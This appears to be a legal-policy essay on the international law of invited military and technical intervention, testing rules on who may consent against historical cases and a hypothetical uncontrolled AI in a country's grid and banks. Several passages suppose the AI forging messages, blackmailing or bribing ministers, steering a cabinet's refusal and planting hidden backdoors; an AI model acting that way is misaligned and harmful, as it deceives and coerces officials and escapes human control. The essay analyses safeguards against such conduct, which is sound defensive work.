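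The objections seem stronger when a government has never agreed to foreign help. A neighbour with good evidence of imminent disaster can plead necessity, without having to treat the cabinet's refusal as consent. Necessity is a defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It puts the burden of proof on the neighbour and does not depend on a theory about the cabinet's state of mind. However, the neighbour must not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and it cannot use necessity to excuse aggression. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity either, which might exclude the country where the AI was built.

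The case for questioning whether a refusal is valid is stronger when the cabinet has already given valid consent and then cancels it, because the neighbour can rely on consent that the cabinet actually gave. If an AI forged the cancellation, the cabinet never withdrew its consent, so the consent continues. If the AI blackmailed ministers into cancelling, one could argue by analogy with Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that the cancellation has no effect.

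This argument is untested. The treaty rules on coercion concern a state's consent to be bound, not its decision to end an arrangement. In the case about Ugandan troops in Congo, the International Court of Justice made it easy for a host to withdraw consent, which protects hosts from visitors who would rather stay. A neighbour that suspects blackmail could reasonably pause its work for a few hours while it seeks confirmation, without reconnecting anything. If the ministers confirm the cancellation and there is no proof of a threat, the engineers should leave. They should also leave if the cabinet seems merely misinformed, because the decision to invoke that error belongs to the host.

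### Checking that a request is genuine

Governments can make forgery much harder by agreeing beforehand on how to confirm a request. Deception and fear are harder to detect, as the table shows.

| Check | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in person | Fake voices, videos and messages | A minister who is mistaken, bribed or afraid |
| Agreement of several office-holders | One official who is deceived, bribed or under threat | Officials who all rely on the same false information |
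| A channel outside the affected networks | Messages that the AI invented or altered on those networks | An impostor who can use the other channel, or a real official who is wrong |
| Codes agreed beforehand | An impostor who does not have the code | A stolen code, or an official who gives the right code for the wrong reasons |

Meeting in person is the most reliable way to confirm someone's identity, and the neighbour's ambassador is usually close enough to do it. The three foreign ministers who heard from the Rubio impostor could have asked the nearest American embassy to check. An in-person meeting takes longer to arrange when the government has left the capital, so the two states should also choose a second meeting place.

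Requiring several office-holders to agree adds protection only if they get their information in different ways. Three ministers who read the same briefing from the same AI offer little more protection than one. It would be more useful to require agreement from a minister, the head of the electricity company and a military commander, at least one of whom has spoken to someone at the affected site.

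A secure channel does not by itself show who is using it. Signal's encryption protected the Rubio impersonator's messages from eavesdroppers, but anyone could have chosen the same display name. A radio or satellite telephone independent of the national network would have the same weakness unless both governments knew who held the handset.

Officials can prove their identity with codes kept on paper, where an AI on the network cannot read them. The US president already carries a card with codes that prove his identity to the military when he gives a nuclear order, though they do not show whether the order is wise. Each official could also have a second code that looks normal but means "I am under threat". An official who was being blackmailed could use it without the AI noticing, though someone who feared for her family might not dare.

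These checks concern the person and do little to test the facts behind the request. The cabinet in the computing centre example would pass all four. To test the facts, the neighbour could have its engineers inspect a site with their own equipment and talk to the staff there before disconnecting anything. In the example, the engineers would then have met the people who were tracking the AI.

The host can also give the checks legal force. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention, a state can rely on a limit to its representative's authority only if it told the other states about the limit before the representative gave consent. A government could therefore notify its neighbours now that no minister may admit a foreign team without a valid code and a second signature. If a minister later issued an invitation alone because an AI had bribed, frightened or merely convinced her, the neighbours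 would know that it did not bind the state.

A rule this strict could also block a genuine request, for instance if the only official with a code was trapped in a building whose electronic doors had failed. The notice could make an exception for small steps, so a request without a code might let foreign engineers fly in and examine a site with local staff beside them, but not switch anything off.

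## Which rule on who may invite best fits the cases

There are six competing rules on when an invitation is valid. Effective control, recognition and democratic legitimacy are alternative tests of who may ask for help. Negative equality and the purpose-based approach limit what a government may ask for, even when its authority is not in doubt. Corten's approach gives the UN Security Council a large part in deciding both questions case by case.

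### Control, recognition and elections

Under the traditional rule, whoever actually runs a country can invite foreign forces into it. Supporters like this rule because outsiders can see who is in control without ruling on another country's constitution. The people who run the ministries can also keep the promises an invitation involves, such as opening an airport or keeping a data centre offline. The rule also stops a politician with no power from inviting an army to put him in office. A government that loses territory does not lose its authority at once, because lawyers traditionally presume that an established government continues.

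Supporters of recognition point out that representing a state means dealing with other states. If those states have already said whom they accept, an invited army does not have to work out who holds which town. Under this rule, a colonel who seizes power in a coup does not immediately gain the right to call in his allies.

In *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War* (Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox, 2023), Fox argues that democratic legitimacy should determine who may invite. If international organisations accept that a candidate won an election but soldiers keep her out of office, other states would still let her appoint ambassadors and sign treaties, so Fox sees no reason to deny her the power to ask for troops. By 2011 observers were monitoring about 80% of national elections, which has weakened the objection sceptics used to raise, that outsiders cannot know what a people wants.

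The Gambia is the rule's best case, but it also shows the rule's difficulties. The Gambian authorities kept European Union observers out of the 2016 election, and Gambian institutions then formally extended the defeated president's term by three months. Corten sees a paradox in outsiders overriding Gambian procedures in the name of respecting Gambian law. The outsiders had reasons to doubt that the Gambian judges were independent, but a hostile neighbour could make the same claim about many countries' courts.

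### Negative equality and the resolution of 1975

Supporters of negative equality point out that governments usually ask for troops when they cannot win alone. That weakness suggests the country is deeply divided over who should rule it. If a foreign army then decides the outcome, it takes that choice away from the people. Help for one side also tends to attract help for the other and prolong the war. The rule is simple to apply, since nobody has to establish whether an invitation was genuine or who controlled the capital.

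The Institute of International Law, a scholarly body, adopted this position at Wiesbaden in 1975. Under Article 2 of its resolution, outside states were to refrain from "giving assistance to parties to a civil war". The ban covered armed forces, weapons, training, and military "instructors or technicians". It did not apply to riots or local disorder. Article 5 allowed counter-intervention, meaning that outsiders could assist one side if the other had already received unlawful foreign help.

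Fox reports that 16 of the Institute's members voted for the resolution, 6 voted against and 16 abstained. Dietrich Schindler, who prepared the text, thought it departed from the classical rule, under which outsiders could help an established government. The members were reacting to the Cold War, when both superpowers produced dubious invitations and the Security Council could rarely judge them.

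### The resolution of 2011 and the purpose-based approach

The Institute of International Law returned to the subject at Rhodes, but its members could not agree on civil wars and left them out. Its *Military assistance on request* (2011) covers riots, sporadic violence and terrorism below the level of a civil war. In those situations, a government may ask for foreign forces to help it against armed groups or individuals. The request must be specific and freely made, and if help follows, the UN Secretary-General must receive notice of the request. Help is unlawful if its object is "to support an established government against its own population".

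The two resolutions are not fully consistent. The 2011 text takes its upper limit from a treaty on internal wars that applies only when rebels control some territory, but the 1975 text has no such requirement. Heavy fighting by rebels who hold no territory could therefore fall under the 1975 ban and arguably also under the 2011 permission.

Some of the wording would also be hard to apply in an AI crisis. The 2011 resolution covers only armed forces, not civilian engineers. It would cover soldiers sent to guard those engineers, but the term "non-State actor" fits awkwardly for a runaway AI with no people behind it. In a civil war, the 1975 ban on military technicians could cover an army's cyber unit even if its members never fired a shot.

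Supporters of the purpose-based approach share the Institute's concern for self-determination but think a complete ban goes too far. They argue that outside troops fighting a foreign terrorist network do not violate a people's right to choose its government, and that leaving the network unchecked may harm that right. Corten's version judges an operation by its object and effects. His main evidence for a legal limit is that states never openly say they are helping a government suppress its own people.

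That silence could have been mere politeness, and a state determined to intervene can easily find an acceptable purpose. But the approach still gives critics a standard to hold it to.

### Corten's emphasis on the Security Council

A state that wants to intervene is a poor judge of whether its invitation is valid. The Security Council can hear both sides and give one public answer, and Corten argues that it has increasingly done so. He thinks others can hardly challenge the consent if the Council accepted the inviter's authority before the operation started.

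The Council can also override an invitation. In 2004 it called for Syrian troops to leave Lebanon, although the Lebanese government had agreed to their presence. An arms embargo can prevent a government from accepting military help it wants.

Corten thinks it would be premature to make the Council's approval a condition of validity, because a veto could then deprive a government of help from a willing neighbour. He also sees a drawback in the Council's recent habit of endorsing invitations without authorising force, since the Council then sets no objectives for the operation and does not supervise those carrying it out.

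### What Fox found in 44 interventions

Fox tested several of these views against the Council's reactions to 44 invited interventions in conflicts under way between 1990 and 2016. He took the conflicts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's database. Each involved a dispute over government or territory and at least 25 battle deaths in a year. He counted only interventions in which a state sent troops, then recorded whether the Council approved the intervention, condemned it, made a neutral statement or said nothing.

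The Council approved 18 interventions and condemned 10. It made neutral statements about eight and was silent on the other eight. The results differed greatly by type:

| Purpose of the intervention | Number | Approved | Condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a government against rebels | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Helping a government against terrorists | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Helping rebels | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Protecting or restoring a government with an electoral claim | 4 | 2 | 0 |

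These figures are hard to reconcile with a general ban on helping governments in civil wars, but they also give little support to the view that a government may always invite whom it likes. In 1998 Senegal sent 2,000 troops to help the president of Guinea-Bissau within 48 hours of an army rebellion, and the Council later called for all foreign troops to leave. But from 2004 to 2008 the Council approved an American-led force helping Iraq's government fight a militia. Neither the length of a conflict nor the number of deaths explained the Council's choices.

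Supporters of negative equality can partly answer this by pointing out that the database classed 37 of the 44 conflicts as internationalised, so foreign help to the rebels may have triggered the exception for counter-intervention in some of them. Fox replies that the Council may not have known about such help, and did not give it as the reason for its approval. The Council approved one intervention and condemned one in the six conflicts that the database classed as purely internal, but six cases are too few to settle the argument.

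Fox and Corten disagree about what the Council's approval proves. Fox counts it as evidence of customary law, because under the UN Charter the Council acts on behalf of all member states. Corten regards the Council as a political body, so its approval matters to custom only if governments believed that the law required or allowed what they did. Corten seems right on this point, since ambassadors often vote for a text to end an argument. But the counts still show what other governments are likely to tolerate, which also matters to a state considering an invitation.

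The study barely covers emergencies without fighting. An AI could cripple a country's banks and hospitals without causing battle deaths, and Fox's criteria would then exclude any foreign intervention.

### The International Law Association's unfinished work

The International Law Association committee that published the 2022 interim report set out to give a fuller account than the Institute's resolutions. It planned to cover rival governments, civil wars and governments implicated in atrocities. Its mandate ran until 2026.

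The committee, by then working on "Military Action with Consent", had two sessions scheduled for 19 and 20 August 2026 in Vienna, according to the programme in the International Law Association's *The Conference*. It is unclear whether the committee delivered its final report there. During the meeting, the association's *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026* listed no report or resolution from this or any other committee. The association plans to publish a full conference report in 2027.

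### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the three cyberattacks of 2022, because nobody doubted who governed those countries.

| Case and inviter | What the inviter controlled | Who recognised the inviter | Security Council | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali 2013, Traoré | The capital and much of the south | Most states, with no serious rival | Members backed him beforehand | Widely accepted |
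| Yemen 2015, Hadi | Part of the south, and shrinking | Gulf states and most others | Affirmed his legitimacy two days earlier | Largely accepted |
| Ukraine 2014, Yanukovych | Nothing | Russia | Only Russia defended him | Rejected |
| Syria 2015, Assad | The capital and part of the country | He kept the UN seat, though many states backed the opposition | Did not rule on the invitation | Right to invite largely unchallenged, targets criticised |
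| Benin 2025, Talon | Nearly everything | Undisputed | Did not authorise force | Mutiny failed, few objections |
| Niger 2023, Bazoum | Nothing, as a captive | ECOWAS and others at first | Press statement but no resolution | No intervention |
| The Gambia 2017, Barrow | Nothing | ECOWAS and the African Union | Endorsed his recognition but did not authorise force | Accepted |
| Grenada 1983, Scoon | Nothing | Mainly the intervening states accepted his authority to invite | The United States vetoed a condemnation | General Assembly deplored it |
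| Haiti 2022, Henry | A cabinet and police, but gangs held much of the capital | Foreign governments and the UN | Authorised a mission | Accepted, but slow |
| Venezuela 2026, Rodríguez | The ministries and army | The United States, and others in practice | Did not settle whether her consent was valid | Disputed |
| Hungary 1956, Kádár | Nothing | The Soviet Union | Soviet veto | General Assembly called for withdrawal |
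| Afghanistan 1979, Karmal | Little without Soviet troops | The Soviet Union at first, though he later kept the UN seat | Soviet veto | General Assembly deplored it |

Ten of these twelve cases had a fairly clear outcome. Nobody intervened in Niger, and lawyers are still arguing about Venezuela.

Recognition fits all ten cases, but only if we exclude recognition given after the intervention began or by states that took part in it. Without that condition, the rule would fail in Afghanistan, where Karmal's government represented the country at the UN after Soviet troops had installed it. The result is also a little circular, because governments that already support a president will tend to accept that president's invitation. The fit may therefore reflect their politics as much as their view of the law.

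The effective control rule fits eight cases, if Henry's weakened cabinet in Haiti had enough control to qualify. It does not fit Yemen or The Gambia, where other states accepted invitations from presidents who had lost the capital or never held it.

Whether a leader was elected explains the cases less well. Other governments accepted requests from unelected leaders in Mali and Haiti, and did not deny Assad's right to ask for help. They did not accept Yanukovych's request, although he had won the presidency in 2010. The Gambia fits the democratic rule best, but Barrow also had the Security Council's support.

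Negative equality fits poorly with the civil wars for which its supporters designed it. The governments of Mali, Yemen and Syria were all fighting organised opponents, yet most states accepted their invitations or at least did not call them invalid. The purpose-based approach fits Mali well and explains why critics of Russia's campaign in Syria concentrated on its targets. It fits Yemen less well, because the coalition there fought to restore a president, and it does not establish who may issue an invitation.

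The interventions in Mali, Yemen, The Gambia and Haiti had the Council's support and were accepted. But in Ukraine, Grenada, Hungary and Afghanistan, the main intervening state was a permanent member that could veto Council action. Marxsen recognises this limit and notes that states resort to self-interested readings of the law when the Council is blocked.

The best working rule seems to be that whoever uninvolved states recognize early may invite, and the Council's support is the most persuasive form of recognition. Effective control is the better guide when those states are divided or have not yet taken a position. The purpose-based approach can then limit what the inviter may request. This combination describes what states have accepted in a dozen unusually contentious cases, and a court might decide one of them differently.

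Even the combination does not address the problem in Venezuela. Rodríguez controls the ministries and other governments deal with her, so the doubt about her consent comes from the threat of force, and a rule about who governs a country does not cover whether that person was free to refuse.

### One AI crisis in three versions

Suppose an AI nobody controls has spread through a country's banks, ports and electricity company. A neighbour with more advanced AI offers to send 40 engineers and 20 armed guards to disconnect three data centres for 72 hours. The country has an elected president, a parliament and a cabinet, and other states recognise its government. The supporters of the six rules had coups and rebellions in mind, so the results below are inferences.

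| Rule | President reachable only over suspect networks | President invites, parliament objects | Cabinet refuses on the affected system's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control | Valid if she sent the request | Depends on whom officials obey | Refusal stands |
| Recognition | Valid if she sent the request | Favours the president, unless parliament clearly has the final say | Refusal stands |
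| Democratic legitimacy | Valid if she sent the request | No clear answer, since voters elected both | Refusal stands |
| Negative equality | No civil war, so no bar | No bar unless the dispute becomes a civil war | No bar, but no permission either |
| Purpose-based approach | Containing the AI is an acceptable aim | Acceptable unless the operation helps one side win | A good aim cannot replace consent |
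| Corten's emphasis on the Council | The Council can confirm who is president, but not who sent the message | The Council can back one side if no member vetoes it | The Council can authorise action despite the refusal |

When the president is reachable only over suspect networks, the six rules agree almost entirely that she may invite intervention. She is the elected and recognised head of state, nobody is fighting her, and she has no rival. The neighbour still has to confirm that she sent the request, using the identity checks already described. After two or three days of silence, the presumption that a government continues should still protect her. If the silence lasted for weeks and a deputy took charge of the emergency, the effective control rule would begin to favour the deputy.

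The rules differ most in the dispute between president and parliament. Under the effective control rule, the neighbour would have to find out whose orders the electricity company and the police are following, and they may be following both sides' orders or neither's. The recognition rule gives a quicker answer, because other states normally treat a head of state as able to speak for the country. But if the constitution plainly requires parliament to approve foreign troops, the neighbour should not send the guards at the president's request alone. It might still send the engineers without them, unless parliament must approve technical help too.

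Democratic legitimacy does not settle this case, because the rule is suited to disputes between the winner of an election and someone who has ignored the result. A supporter of the rule might prefer whichever body was elected more recently, but the right to invite would then depend on the electoral calendar. Negative equality would matter only if the quarrel became a civil war. The 1975 resolution would then bar the neighbour from helping either side, even if the AI kept spreading, unless an exception applied.

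Corten's test of object and effects could expose a danger the other rules miss. If one of the three data centres carries parliament's communications, disconnecting it may decide the political dispute, even if the neighbour wants only to stop the AI. The engineers could reduce that effect by moving parliament's services to a clean system first or leaving that centre until last. If neither is possible, the president's request looks much more like an invitation to help one side win.

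The third version shows that these rules can do little without a request. The cabinet governs the country and other states recognise it, so its refusal counts even though an affected system advised it. The ministers still made the decision. A supporter of democratic legitimacy could object that voters did not elect the software, but they did not elect the civil servants who usually advise ministers either. Only the Security Council could change the result, by authorising the operation under Chapter VII. The informal endorsement Corten describes would not be enough, because there would be no invitation to endorse.

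Simple rules may be more useful in an AI crisis than they were in Fox's data. Fox borrows the lawyer Thomas Franck's argument that simple rules work best when no trusted body can apply complicated ones, and concludes that the Security Council's activity since the Cold War has made blanket rules less necessary. But if the AI came from a company in one of the Council's permanent members, that government might block any decision. States would then need a rule they can apply without the Council, and recognition before the crisis is the easiest to prepare.

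### A helper that is hard to remove

None of the six rules requires that the host be able to end the assistance later. Under the 2011 resolution, a host may formally withdraw its consent at any time, and the assisting state may not use its help to force the host to subordinate its sovereign rights. But if the neighbour's AI is by then protecting the power grid, the host may be unable to send the engineers home without risking a blackout, and each renewal of its consent would be less convincing as a free choice.

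The neighbour might also want to stay. It could learn how the host's networks work and win contracts to rebuild them. It might come to favour the president who invited it over the parliament that objected. A state with much stronger AI could help the most but could also most easily exploit its position.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival great powers that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals who remained afraid might attack before the United States acquired such AI. The paper does not discuss invited intervention, but its methods for making a promise credible could be useful to a worried host.

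One method is a costly signal, which means accepting a burden that an insincere state would probably avoid. For instance, a government can make a promise publicly so that breaking it would damage its reputation. The neighbour in the example could announce that its engineers will leave after 72 hours and deposit a large sum with a third state, which would pay it to the host if they stayed longer.

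Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in such signals. A "power shift" can make a penalty too small, because a state that has gained a great advantage may willingly pay it. The neighbour, for example, might give up its deposit in exchange for lasting control of the host's electricity network. A "type shift" occurs when a state's intentions change, because new leaders take office or the old ones find that they like having power. Even if a prime minister makes a promise sincerely, a successor may not keep it.

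Their other method, a foreclosure guarantee, tries to make abuse difficult or impossible. It should be less vulnerable to both weaknesses because it depends less on what the neighbour wants later. The engineers could run their tools only on the host's own machines, with no connection to the neighbour's systems. The software could stop working after 72 hours unless the host entered a new code. Specialists from a third state could inspect the networks for hidden access before the team left.

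These safeguards have weaknesses too. A tool's scheduled expiry might come while copies of the rogue AI are still active, putting the host under great pressure to renew it. Inspectors might miss a backdoor planted by an AI more capable than their own. Patell and Guest admit that credible commitments are hard to make when a state is certain to gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful when the other side is unsure of that state's intentions, since a modest increase in confidence may then be enough.

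The host needs the neighbour's promise to hold only until the engineers have left and their access has ended, which is an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival seeking reassurance from the United States. But the neighbour has less to fear from the host. The United States would reassure such a rival to avoid a war, whereas a small country in the middle of a blackout can threaten very little. The host's best leverage is that it can withhold the invitation, so it should insist on the safeguards before the engineers arrive.

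A host could also invite more than one helper. If two states that distrust each other supply half the team each, both have a reason to report the other's misconduct. But they may also argue over every step while the AI spreads, so a host that wants speed may still choose its strongest neighbour. It could first ask a weaker neighbour to keep a team ready to take over.
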